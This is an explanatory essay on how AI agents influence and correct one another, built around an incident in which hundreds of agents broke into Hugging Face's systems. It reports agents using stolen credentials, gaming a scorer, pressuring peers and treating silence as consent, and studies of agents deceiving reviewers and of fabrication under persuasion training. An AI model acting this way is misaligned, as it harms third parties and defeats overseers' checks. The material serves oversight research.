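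Most attackers believed that a scorer would read their records and disqualify anyone who had cheated. They attacked mainly to find out how it worked, not to get the answers, which they already knew how to produce. OpenAI ran no such check, so the attack rested partly on an honest mistake. Correcting that mistake wouldn't have made the agents safe, because they could still have submitted the answers they had obtained by cheating.

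### The email veto

One agent wanted a dataset that its owner had not made public. It realised it could send email through a machine the agents had broken into, and considered sending the owner, a real researcher, a single polite message explaining the research and asking for access. But it then worried that "Direct emailing real researcher could be seen social engineering", which means manipulating people to gain access. It posted a request to the other agents for "CONSENT_or_VETO".

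Another agent considered whether such an email would go against the task. In the investigators' paraphrase, it concluded that the email was probably unwanted contact or social engineering. It vetoed the email and seems to have advised getting the data only through Hugging Face itself. The first agent wrote in its reasoning, "Clear VETO, do not email. Good." It noted who had vetoed the email and why, and appears to have complied.

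A message from one model does seem to have kept another from contacting a real person under false pretences, or something close to them. But this was easy because the asker was undecided, had thought of the objection before anyone else raised it, and had requested the veto, so the message didn't have to interrupt a plan in progress. It also isn't clear that considering an email was unsafe behaviour, so the case may not count towards uptake.

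The asker also gave up little by complying. It lost one way of getting one dataset, while the wider attack went on. If the investigators paraphrased the advice correctly, the veto even directed the asker back towards the company the agents were attacking.

Wijk and colleagues say the vetoing agent had probably joined the attack itself. The asker called it 38148C. An agent with that handle had found working Hugging Face credentials, shared them with the board, and later made the breakthrough that set off the main attack. The investigators don't link that agent to the veto, and agents occasionally confused one another's handles. If it was the same agent, it had done as much as any other to make the attack possible before it objected to the email.

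### How the attack drew agents in

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved before one of them confirmed, on 11 July, that it could get files from Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose rapidly.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One said so, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the conformity that models show in laboratory tests. The agents also had other reasons to join, since their peers had found a method that worked and might help the agents with their own tasks.

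An AI labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, often giving an agent more than one label. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 were labelled as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. A model's stated reasons can also leave out what influenced it, as Hu and Qu found with inserted text, so peer influence may have been stronger than it appears from these labels.

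Controlled experiments can separate some of these influences. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. After the same warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the shared record contained a teammate's cheat without a label, and 82% cheated when the record marked that cheat as accepted.

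This suggests one reason a veto could stop the email but moral doubts rarely stopped the attack. Nobody had tried the email, whereas the attack was visibly working and had hundreds of participants. The comparison is loose because those experiments involved cheating on code rather than breaking into a company, and the warning tests used only one model.

### Pressure on reluctant agents

One agent coordinated much of the research into cheating and sent hundreds of assignments. It assigned some agents to find others with little computing budget left and persuade them to run experiments for the group. These experiments could ruin a recruit's own task. The recruiters looked especially for "poisoned" agents, which had already seen their answer and so expected the imagined scorer to disqualify them.

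An agent called KAM1196A promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. In a message that investigators had to piece together from two parts, another agent argued that KAM1196A had no score left to lose and that the result "saves hundreds", and asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but decided that "continuity and fairness says go". The investigators couldn't confirm that it went ahead.

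A second recruit had a very large budget left and worried about giving up its chance of success. Other agents told it "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW", and it eventually concluded, "Sacrifice rational." The investigators didn't find out what happened next. A third agent got permission to run an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath", and it decided to go ahead.

Unlike the agents that followed the crowd, these recruits received arguments that addressed their own objections. The arguments were that the recruit would lose little and others would gain a lot, and in one case they also appealed to an earlier promise. Like the email veto, they worked on agents that were already half persuaded. Nobody counted how many recruits refused, so these cases don't give a success rate for harmful persuasion, just as the veto doesn't give one for restraint. The immediate damage was to the recruit's own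 test run, although the experiments helped a project to deceive the scorer.

Agents could also get one another to stop dangerous experiments when these threatened the group. One agent urged another to try an experiment that might permanently crash the agent running it. The second agent agreed, announced the attempt and never reported back. Within minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat it, and agents became much more cautious about such experiments. In another case, an agent told others to stop a test after all the volunteers running it had gone silent.

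So these agents could act on a warning. The warnings that worked here protected the agents' own runs and their shared project, and the agents could heed them without any concern for Hugging Face.

### Holds, silence and signatures

The email asker used a convention that the agents had developed for other purposes. They shared files and machines, and posted words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. One agent, for example, needed to replace a missing file that belonged to an unresponsive teammate. It looked up what the group had done before and announced a countdown. When no veto arrived, it replaced the file, and the teammate later thanked it.

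That makes it hard to tell whether the asker gave up the email because the objection convinced it or because it treated a veto as an order, whatever the reason behind it.

Agents could also use the convention to justify harmful acts. One agent had obtained credentials for a cloud service and, in the investigators' paraphrase, reasoned that there was no hold on them and that the board didn't prohibit their use. It treated its peers' lack of objection as permission, which they had no right to give.

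Another agent announced a higher-stakes plan and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it. It allowed about 40 seconds, and when nobody answered, it proceeded. The agent in the email case had asked a question and got an answer, but this one treated silence as consent. An agent running a long command might not have seen the message before the deadline. Agents also ignored holds, and at least one complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold.

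On 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Another agent's reasoning described the weakness: "Shared board unauthenticated, names can be posted by anyone." Some agents began to sign their messages. To sign, the sender posts a public key and attaches to each message a code that only the holder of the matching private key could have made. Anyone can check the code against the public key.

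By the end of that day, 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. Several used the keys to check who was issuing orders to go ahead or hold. One agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature showed only that the message came from whoever had posted the key, not that the sender had any authority from OpenAI or that the order was a good one.

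### Refusals and reports to humans

One agent declined to take part. It found a Hugging Face account that had uploaded malicious datasets, and inferred that another agent probably controlled the account. According to the investigators' paraphrase, the agent decided that this was malicious activity and that it should stay away. A different agent chose not to delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen credentials.

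Both these agents restrained themselves. Wijk and colleagues describe no case in which one agent persuaded another to leave the attack. They mention other agents that made small changes for ethical reasons, but conclude that such concerns rarely limited what the agents did.

No agent told a human either. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. One noticed evidence of a serious breach and wrote, "We can notify? No user." Another decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. OpenAI had given these agents no obvious way to reach a person, and they didn't look for a way. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as the email asker had done.

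A reporting channel might have changed this, judging by a Google DeepMind experiment described in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026). DeepMind set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 maths problems and gave them a message board and a private form for reporting faults. One agent found a way to cheat the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the 34 remaining problems.

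In that group, 24% of the agents refused to cheat and objected, some by filing reports or protesting on the board. Another 9% exploited the fault without hesitation, and 5% hesitated and then joined them. Most of the rest never noticed. The objectors outnumbered the cheats but couldn't stop the cheating. Nobody was monitoring the reports, and the agents had no way to remove a false proof or penalise whoever had submitted it. Clark's summary has a category for agents that hesitated and then cheated, but none for agents that cheated and then stopped because a peer objected.

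### Why one veto gives no success rate

The email veto is one apparent success. Nobody counted the objections that failed, or how often agents dropped a harmful step without an objection.

The case wasn't a random sample, because the AI agents that searched the records had instructions to select the most relevant or interesting entries. A memorable veto was therefore more likely to reach the investigators than a routine objection that nobody heeded. Even if the case were a random sample, a single success would give a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate.

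None of the investigators' twelve searches of the full set of transcripts looked specifically for agents trying to restrain each other on ethical grounds. One search covered teamwork, which might include vetoes, but the investigators had little time to study its results. They also counted 3,810 coordination messages between 7 and 13 July, but that figure includes assignments, plans and orders to go ahead as well as vetoes. Someone could probably get a proper count from the records by sorting the objections by what they were meant to protect.

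#### The investigators' caveats

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, do most of the reading, and checked selected parts by hand. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and the investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

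GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. A model used as an overseer could have the same problem, because it has to read the same kind of record and could be persuaded by the target's reasoning before it responds.

Other gaps in the evidence matter less for the veto. The investigators estimate that their data covered a little over 90% of the board's activity up to 13 July. At least 7% of the transcripts contained some faked records of commands, though the cases the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI limited how many passages of raw reasoning the investigators could publish, so readers can see the asker's words but know the vetoing agent's reasoning mainly from a paraphrase.

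#### Peers and overseers

Even if a proper count showed that these agents usually obeyed a veto, a company couldn't infer from it how well an overseer would work. Nobody had given the vetoing agent the job of preventing harm, and it was answering one question that a peer had chosen to ask. An overseer would have had to object to the attack as well as the email.

The vetoing agent also had the same goal as the asker, so it had a reason to let most of the attack continue. The two very likely ran on the same model, so they probably shared any blind spot from training. An overseer built on that model might have the same blind spot, but its operator could at least give it different instructions and make sure it had nothing to gain from the attack.

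A dedicated overseer might do better than a peer for these reasons. It might also do worse, because it would have to interrupt agents that hadn't asked for advice. The incident included no such overseer, so it isn't evidence either way.

### OpenAI's explanation

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other models away from their goal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer an agent was allowed to reason, the more likely it was to take part in these discussions.

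OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool for communicating with other agents. It believes this habit spread to improvised channels, and that later training sometimes rewarded it. The same training may have made agents more willing to accept both vetoes and invitations to join the attack, although OpenAI doesn't test that.

Instructions from the developer seem to have had a far larger effect than objections from peers. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and harness from its coding product Codex. The models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its level with the lighter prompts used for research. The system prompt is in-context steering, but it is present from the start, and OpenAI changed the harness too. OpenAI also doesn't report whether these agents saw a board full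 of peers already committed to an attack.

OpenAI also tried its "auto-review" system, in which a second model reads certain risky commands before they run and either blocks them or asks the user to confirm, on transcripts from the incident. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. This is good evidence that one model can recognise such behaviour in another, but the system blocks actions rather than persuading the agent to behave safely. The test also did not show how the agents would react to a refusal, and these agents were unusually persistent in looking for another route.

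As part of its response, OpenAI plans to train agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels. This should make recruiters less effective, but it could also make an agent ignore a sound warning from a peer, such as the email veto, which came through an unverified channel. A model trained only to resist had this problem in DuET-PD.

### The AI Village

The AI Village, a public project, is a longer-running comparison. It gives 27 different models shared goals, internet access and a group chat. One summer, when the agents had to maximise scores, many thought about how to change the scoring or game the measure. They sometimes corrected themselves or each other.

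The project gives no rate for vetoes or peer pressure. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to go along when DeepSeek-V3.2 pressed an invented performance measure on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But agents also accepted instructions from peers for no clear reason. When the group had to train its own leader, GPT-5.5 proposed an inadequate specification, and Claude Opus 4.7 immediately agreed and expanded it. Opus's memory seemed to have primed it to seek consensus.

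The AI Village suggests that a group of different models may catch more cheating than a group of copies, because different models are less likely to share a weakness. That is plausible, and nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of one model. But the Village's agents also keep their safeguards on, can email the staff, and get no reward for succeeding. Any of these differences could explain why they behaved better on impossible goals.

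It also observes that the GPT-5.6 agents in the Village have begun to set themselves stricter limits on contacting people than their prompts require. One filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, although its assigned goal was to contact other AI agents. If the agents in the incident had a similar reluctance from training, the agent that asked about the email and the one that vetoed it may both have been inclined against sending it from the start. An objection to hacking would have had much less existing reluctance to draw on, since hundreds of their peers were hacking with evident enthusiasm.

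## The same channel used for harm

An overseer's warning reaches a target model through the target's context, and so does anything a harmful agent writes. A developer who makes a model easier to correct therefore needs to know whether the change also makes the model easier to mislead. The target can also reply to the overseer and try to persuade it to drop its objection.

Among the nine models that Tan and colleagues tested, those that accepted more corrections also tended to give up more right answers, with a correlation of 0.86 on factual questions and 0.59 on safety questions. But GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B accepted almost the same share of corrections on safety questions, while Qwen gave up about three times as large a share of its right answers in response to misleading arguments. A model can therefore be open to correction without being equally open to harmful persuasion, and training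 can widen the gap, as Holistic DPO did on safety questions.

Models have also persuaded frontier models to comply with harmful requests, and many papers study such attacks. Researchers have paid much less attention to persuasion between agents doing ordinary work.

### Agents that argue with their reviewer

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, put pairs of agents in five simulated workplaces. In three of them, one agent submits a proposal and the other, the reviewer, approves or rejects it. The reviewer is doing an overseer's job, so here the agent under supervision tries to persuade its supervisor. Every proposal has a fault that should lead to rejection:

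- In the data protection review, a new software feature breaks the company's privacy policy, which follows EU law.
- In the code review, a program has a security hole or makes rounding errors with money.
- In the methodology review, a scientific report omits an analysis that the researchers had committed to in advance, and states that it followed the plan.

The reviewer can read the relevant documents. In the code review it can also run tests, including one that exposes the fault.

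In control runs, the submitting agent presents the proposal neutrally and accepts the first decision. In the other runs, the researchers told it to win approval by one of three means, which they define by how each affects the reviewer's decision:

- Persuasion offers information, arguments or framing that the reviewer takes into its own reasoning. The agent must not invent facts.
- Deception introduces false information. The agent may claim whatever helps.
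- Coercion threatens or imposes costs. The agent gets extra tools that can harm the reviewer's standing or a named person's.

Each agent can send up to four messages. The outcome is the approval rate, compared with about 8% in the control runs. The approval rate measures behaviour, because the reviewer files a binding decision, but each decision is a single act in a simulation.

| Means | Data protection | Code | Methodology | All three | All three, rule-abiding runs only |
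|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | +16.2 | +27.4 | +10.4 | +18.9 | +17.7 |
| Deception | +36.9 | +31.4 | +13.6 | +31.2 | +35.5 |
| Coercion | −0.7 | +13.9 | +8.6 | +5.7 | +15.0 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. The last column includes only runs in which the agent used the assigned means and kept to the rules. Smith and colleagues think this column overstates the effect of coercion, because the remaining runs are no longer a fair comparison with the control. All the figures show what models can do when told to win approval, not how often they would try to do so unprompted.

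Deception worked best, and threats added little. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and called it irrelevant in 77%. They never gave a threat as the reason in an approval message. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats in these reviews, yet it won approval as often (18%) as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its runs. A model that resists threats can still be deceived, so open pressure is a poor test of an overseer.

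The three means overlapped in practice. An AI grader found false claims in 57% of persuasion runs, where the rules forbade them, compared with 3.5% of control runs. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.4 to 81% for Grok 4.20. Many of these claims may have been honest mistakes, since the agents admitted to a falsehood afterwards in only about a third of the runs that contained one. The effect of persuasion hardly changes when all runs with a detected falsehood are excluded (last column of the table), so arguments without one were enough to get bad proposals approved.

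Some of the effect may come from asking again. A control run ended at the reviewer's first decision, but a persuasion run continued after a rejection, which gave the reviewer more chances to approve. Persuasion had raised approvals by only 1.5 points at the reviewer's first reply, but by 19.1 points at the last. The study has no condition in which the agent resubmits the proposal without an argument, so nobody can separate the effect of persistence from that of persuasion.

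This suggests that making the first rejection final would be a simple defence. It would probably have prevented most of the bad approvals, but it would also stop an agent from pointing out a reviewer's mistake.

### Large shifts and zeros

The effect of persuasion varies widely between pairs of models, which can't be seen in the averages. The table shows the effect for each submitting agent and reviewer. Each cell gives the change in percentage points in the data protection, code and methodology reviews, in that order, and includes all runs.

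| Submitting agent | Reviewer: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Reviewer: Gemma 4 31B | Reviewer: GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +4 / +57 / 0 | +46 / +55 / +5 | +28 / +34 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −5 / +15 / 0 | +1 / +39 / +23 | +1 / +19 / +2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −9 / +8 / +26 | +45 / +49 / −5 | +41 / +19 / +1 |
| GPT-5.4 | −3 / +17 / +5 | +15 / +27 / +35 | +40 / +42 / +39 |
| Grok 4.20 | −5 / +2 / +4 | 0 / +10 / +34 | +22 / +4 / +7 |
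| Kimi K2.6 | −2 / +41 / +1 | +34 / +24 / +4 | +39 / +36 / +6 |

Smith and colleagues could test 50 combinations statistically. With persuasion, approvals rose significantly in 29 of them and fell significantly in one. In the four combinations they could not test, the reviewer never approved anything, with or without persuasion.

Opus 4.6 had little or no effect on Sonnet 4.6 in two of the reviews but raised Sonnet's approval rate by 57 percentage points in the third. The two low estimates are fairly precise. In the data protection review, the 95% confidence interval for the change is −0.9 to 9.5 points. In the methodology review, Sonnet approved none of the 100 proposals that Opus argued for, so its true approval rate there is very likely below 4%.

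Many of the other small figures are less informative. For a single pair, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 13 points or more in the data protection review, 17 in the code review and 24 in the methodology review. It could easily miss a 5-point effect, which would still matter if an agent submitted thousands of proposals.

A zero result can also reflect a weak persuader. Grok 4.20 never got Gemma to approve a proposal in the data protection review, but Gemini 3.1 Pro raised Gemma's approvals by 45 points on the same proposals. A company that tested Gemma only against Grok would have wrongly concluded that Gemma was a safe reviewer.

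#### The same models as peers

The other two workplaces have no reviewer. In one, two assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. The persuader got its preferred time in 36% of runs, compared with 3% in the control, but another 35% ended with no meeting, so the average result was no better. Most of these negotiations failed because the persuader refused a compromise that Sonnet offered.

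In the other, two agents work on separate approaches to a research problem and post their findings on a shared forum. One has secret instructions to draw the other away from its assigned approach, and can do so only through its posts. Another model grades how far the second agent's work has moved towards the first agent's approach.

Persuasion raised the share of agents that changed direction by an average of 21 percentage points. The increase was 62 points when Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect another copy of itself, although in the methodology review it had never persuaded a copy to approve anything. GPT-5.4 mini had no effect on Sonnet. In some runs, the researchers also gave the persuader written advice, which may have increased the effect.

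This is the study's best evidence about conduct because it follows an agent's work over many sessions. But it is often sensible for a researcher to switch to a more promising approach, whereas a reviewer has a written standard to apply. That may be why Sonnet held firm against another instance of itself as a reviewer but not as a researcher.

#### What a zero means for correction

If persuasion has no effect on a reviewer, that is evidence that the reviewer can resist that persuader on that kind of proposal. It is little evidence about whether persuasion can correct a reviewer, because every proposal in the study deserved rejection. No reviewer started out wrong and then received a good argument for changing its decision. A reviewer could score zero because it weighs arguments well, or because it never changes a decision, like the model in DuET-PD that was trained only to resist persuasion.

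The study therefore covers only the harmful side of selectivity. If harmful persuasion has no effect, selectivity could be anywhere from 0 to 100 points. If it raises wrong decisions by 57 points, selectivity can't exceed 43 points, even if the model accepts every good correction.

Opus often persuaded Sonnet in the code review, so Sonnet isn't simply stubborn. But that doesn't show whether Opus could correct it. The researchers could test this by adding sound proposals that Sonnet first rejects, and having Opus argue for those as well as for the faulty ones. This would measure both parts of selectivity for the same pair of models.

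### Honest and dishonest persuaders

An honest overseer can only use claims it believes to be true, while a liar can use all of those and invent others. If the target can't check anything, the liar's best message is at least as persuasive as the honest overseer's, and often more so.

Supervising AI through debate relies on the more hopeful premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* explains. In a debate, an opponent refutes the lie, but an agent that receives a message during a task usually has no opponent to help it and has to find the lie itself. The paper reports an advantage for sincere debaters, but its experiments concern subjective questions, where a liar has less to invent.

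Checkable evidence can reverse the liar's advantage. Suppose a lie succeeds with probability L if the target believes it and D if the target exposes it, and the target exposes a share c of lies. An honest message succeeds with probability H. The honest message does better when

(1 − c)L + cD < H

which, if L is larger than D, is the same as

c > (L − H)/(L − D)

With invented values of 80% for L, 50% for H and 10% for D, the target has to expose more than 43% of lies before honesty works better than lying. Checks also confirm honest claims, which raises H and lowers the threshold. An honest overseer can therefore invite a check that a liar would want to avoid, for example by saying "Check which server you are on first" instead of only claiming that the server is the wrong one.

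#### When the target can check

The data protection review shows that having the evidence available isn't enough to protect a reviewer from deception. All three reviewers had the policy and the feature's documentation in their context. Deception didn't help against Sonnet 4.6, whose approvals were 2 points below the control on average across the six persuaders. In one rejection, Sonnet dismissed a claim as "an unverifiable, in-conversation fabrication". Gemma and GPT-5.4 mini often accepted what the other agent told them. Deception raised their approvals by 53 and 60 points, about twice as much as persuasion did (23 and 28 points).

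Sonnet did much worse when it couldn't check claims against the documents. GPT-5.4's deception raised Sonnet's approval rate by 7 points in the data protection review and by 63 in the code review. Smith and colleagues read a random sample of 30 code approvals from deception runs in which the grader had found no false claim. In 24 of them, the reviewer had relied at least partly on claims about how the software would be deployed, which no document confirmed or contradicted. The two reviews also differ in other ways, so whether the claims could be checked may explain only part of the gap.

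A target can check every fact and still reach the wrong decision. In about 60% of the approvals that followed persuasion, the reviewer had changed its view of how serious an issue was. A test can prove that a fault exists but not how serious it is, so checks protect a target better against invented facts than against a slanted account of true ones.

An overseer's warnings depend on the same kind of judgement. The target can check whether a database holds customer records, but it may still argue that losing them would be acceptable. The overseer has a stronger case if the owner has already said in writing that the records must not be lost.

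The reviewers in these experiments had to answer with their reasoning mode switched off, while the agents trying to persuade them could reason before each message. A reviewer that could reason might check more claims, so the results may overstate how easily such a reviewer would be persuaded.

### What training for persuasion teaches

If a false claim persuades better than a true one, a model trained to persuade may learn to make false claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,221 criminal trials from the records of London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented claims were easy to identify. Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B played the prosecutor, and a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played a juror.

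The prosecutor made three arguments, and after each one the juror reported how likely it was to convict. The study therefore measured stated beliefs, not conduct. Training used reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. Apart from a small bonus for using the right format, the reward was

juror's final belief − juror's initial belief

After 100 training steps, the prosecutors were far more persuasive. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each raised a sceptical juror's belief, which started at 0.10, by an average of 0.86, compared with 0.49 and 0.37 respectively before training. But they also made more fabricated claims, up from about one per case to more than six, and used over 25% more kinds of misaligned strategy per case, meaning ways of distorting the evidence or pressuring the juror, though the researchers had not asked them to.

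The dishonesty carried over to tasks outside the training. In simulated conversations about house viewings and nutrition, both models fabricated substantially more than before, and Qwen3-8B fabricated more than twice as much. In *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026), Nimet Bozdag and colleagues also trained models to persuade, and as the title indicates, other models readily gave up correct answers.

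Wei and colleagues also examined which strategies were associated with larger changes in belief, after adjusting for the strength of each case and the experimental set-up. Several dishonest strategies ranked near the top, but so did some honest ones, including logical argument. Honest persuasion could apparently earn a high reward too, but the reward did not favour it over dishonest persuasion.

Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. The researchers asked the models whether claims the models had invented were true. Versions from later in training accepted more of the same false claims than earlier versions, and all versions did worse when answering as prosecutor. Training had apparently made the models worse at distinguishing the evidence from what they had made up.

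#### A better persuader as a worse overseer

The same problem could arise if a developer trained an overseer by rewarding it whenever its target stopped, which Wei and colleagues didn't do. A warning that a database holds live customer records may stop a coding agent whether or not it is true, so the overseer could learn to give that warning about every database. The measured uptake of its warnings would rise, but it would also interrupt safe agents. Any agent that checked the warnings would have good reason to ignore them.

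An overseer also has to judge whether something is wrong before it writes. If training for persuasion damages its ability to recognise false claims, as it did with the prosecutors, the overseer may become more convincing but less often right. Shen and colleagues trained their supervisor with a reward that was safer in this respect, because it depended on whether the agent finished its task correctly rather than on whether the agent agreed.

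Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in 73% of cases after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all cases after training against a sceptical one. If developers train targets to resist persuasion and then train overseers to persuade them anyway, the overseers may learn to fabricate evidence more often.

### Attempts to keep a persuader honest

Wei and colleagues tried three kinds of remedy. The first was to teach the prosecutor which strategies were acceptable. Before reinforcement learning, adding definitions to the prompt cut misaligned strategies by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. Combining the definitions with fine-tuning on honest examples cut them by 16% to 45%, depending on the model and who had written the examples. But most of the improvement soon disappeared when reinforcement learning rewarded persuasion alone. In its written reasoning, the model could identify the forbidden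 strategies, but it still used them.

The second remedy changed the reward. A judge model counted the misaligned strategies in each case, and the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one:

reward = change in belief − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies

This worked much better, especially after fine-tuning on honest examples written by GPT-5.4 mini, but the prosecutors were less persuasive than those trained without a penalty.

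| Training | Misaligned strategies, Qwen3-4B | Misaligned strategies, Qwen3-8B | Change in juror's belief, Qwen3-4B | Change in juror's belief, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion only | up over 25% | up over 25% | up 76% | up 132% |
| With penalty | down 57% | down 55% | up 27% | up 26% |
| With penalty, after honest examples | down 72% | down 61% | up 31% | up 49% |

The penalty runs lasted 200 steps and the others 100, so the comparison is approximate. With both the penalty and the examples, the small models had a similar balance of persuasiveness and honesty to GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5. Losing some persuasiveness to gain honesty is probably acceptable for an overseer, since its warnings are only useful if they are true.

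The third remedy trained the prosecutor to recognise fabricated claims. The prosecutor became almost perfect at this, but it still used about as many misaligned strategies as one without the extra training. The penalty reduced misconduct but did not significantly improve detection. A developer therefore can't assume that an overseer will be honest just because it passes a test of spotting lies.

The success of the penalty also depends on the judge. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B played the juror and counted misaligned strategies for both the penalty and the final evaluation. A prosecutor could lower its count by giving up misaligned strategies or by using versions this judge failed to recognise. Having a different model or human readers do the final count would be a better check.

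The penalty also reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion. The reverse would protect a target better, since the reviewers in *Inter-Agent Influence* usually recognised and disregarded threats but often believed false claims.

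## Whose correction a model accepts

A model that can't check a claim can still consider who made it. If it yielded only to speakers who are usually right, it would accept most good corrections and few harmful ones without judging any argument. This works only if the model responds to signs that actually correlate with reliability and that unreliable speakers can't fake.

### Group labels

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether a model follows its peers more readily when they belong to its own group. They asked 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions, then repeated the ones each model had answered correctly by itself. The repeated question appeared in a fresh context, after the answers of seven peers. The researchers wrote those answers, and all seven gave the same wrong letter without a reason.

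The researchers told the model its own group in one sentence of the system prompt and labelled each answer with the peer's group. They tried three pairs of groups: the meaningless names Group Blue and Group Green; AI assistants and humans; and the model's own family and GPT models. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials.

| Grouping | Wrong peers from the model's own group | Wrong peers from the other group |
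|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Sharing a group raised conformity by about three points on average, and belonging to another group lowered it by nearly six. Conformity fell most when the groups were colours, which carry no information about who is likely to be right. The rise for a model's own family was not statistically significant. The other family was always GPT, so the fall for that family may reflect something these models have learned about GPT rather than a general tendency to discount other families.

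The study measures only harmful revision, because it has no trials in which the model starts out wrong and its peers are right. Less conformity to wrong answers may therefore not mean that the model is better protected. A model that discounts everything another group tells it will also discount that group's corrections. Labels would then reduce both helpful and harmful revision, and selectivity, the difference between the two, might hardly change.

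In some trials, one of the seven peers gave the right answer, which is closer to an overseer's position. When that peer came from the other group and the six wrong ones came from the model's own, conformity rose from 16.7%, the rate when nobody dissented, to 21.4%. A correct dissenter from the model's own group made almost no difference (16.4%). A human who correctly contradicted a group of AIs didn't help either, as conformity was 20.0% with the human and 17.4% without. A lone overseer that the target sees as an outsider could therefore make the target more likely to accept the error the overseer objects to.

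All these figures come from models that had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to reason first, conformity to unlabelled peers halved to 6.7%. Most of the label effects became too small to detect, including the one where an outsider's correct answer backfired. Agents usually reason before they act, so group labels probably affect them less, unless the operator has limited their reasoning to save money.

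Safety credentials had a stronger effect than groups. In the six-peer experiment by Qu and colleagues, giving one peer a job title had moved answers by about five points at most. In the credential experiment, the researchers described some peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" and others as lacking that status. When they didn't state the model's own status, it followed a wrong majority in 19.6% of trials if the majority had the credential and 6.2% if it didn't. When the model had the credential too, it followed a wrong majority with the credential in 23.5% of trials. This rose to 35.8% when one peer without the credential gave the right answer. The credential was a single unverified sentence, which an attacker could write as easily as an honest overseer.

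### Choosing the overseer's model family

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of models that had really disagreed. Seven open-weight models labelled short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal, and explained their choices. When two models gave different labels, one of them read the other's label and explanation alongside its own, then chose again. The researchers repeated each step ten times to estimate

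shift towards label y = P(y after reading the peer) − P(y alone)

They averaged the positive shifts into an influence score from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the model always switches) and counted the negative shifts separately as backfiring. The score again measures answers, regardless of which label was right.

Most influence scores were above 0.5. Average scores varied almost twice as much across the models being persuaded as across the models persuading them. Gemma 27B was the most easily persuaded on all three tasks, with scores of 0.78 to 0.89. Yet when working alone, it gave the same label every time to 99.95% of the sarcasm texts, so a model's consistency is a poor guide to how well it will resist persuasion.

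Specific pairs of models could behave very differently. On sarcasm, Qwen 72B's influence score on Llama 70B was 0.53, but Llama's score on Qwen was only 0.13. When Llama's influence backfired and shifted Qwen's answers the wrong way, the effect was strong (−0.58). Removing Qwen's own first answer from the prompt raised Llama's influence on it from 0.13 to 0.76, while removing Llama's first answer did not change Qwen's influence on Llama. For some targets, then, an overseer's message may work much better if the context no longer contains the target's own case for its plan, though a harmful message would benefit just as much.

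These results give little reason to choose an overseer from the target's own family in the hope that the target will accept more of its corrections. GPT-OSS 20B was less open to correction from other families than from itself, while Llama 70B was more open to it. The comparison is also uneven, because a model can disagree with itself only on texts it labels inconsistently, whereas two different models can also disagree on texts that each labels consistently.

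Accuracy is the better reason to use an overseer from another family. Laustsen and colleagues found that pairs of models from different families ended up with more accurate labels than pairs of the same model, and that small models gained more from large advisers than large models did from small ones. An overseer from another family is also less likely to share the target's blind spots. The discount that Soffer and colleagues found applies to labels naming a model's family, and an operator can leave the overseer's family out of its messages.

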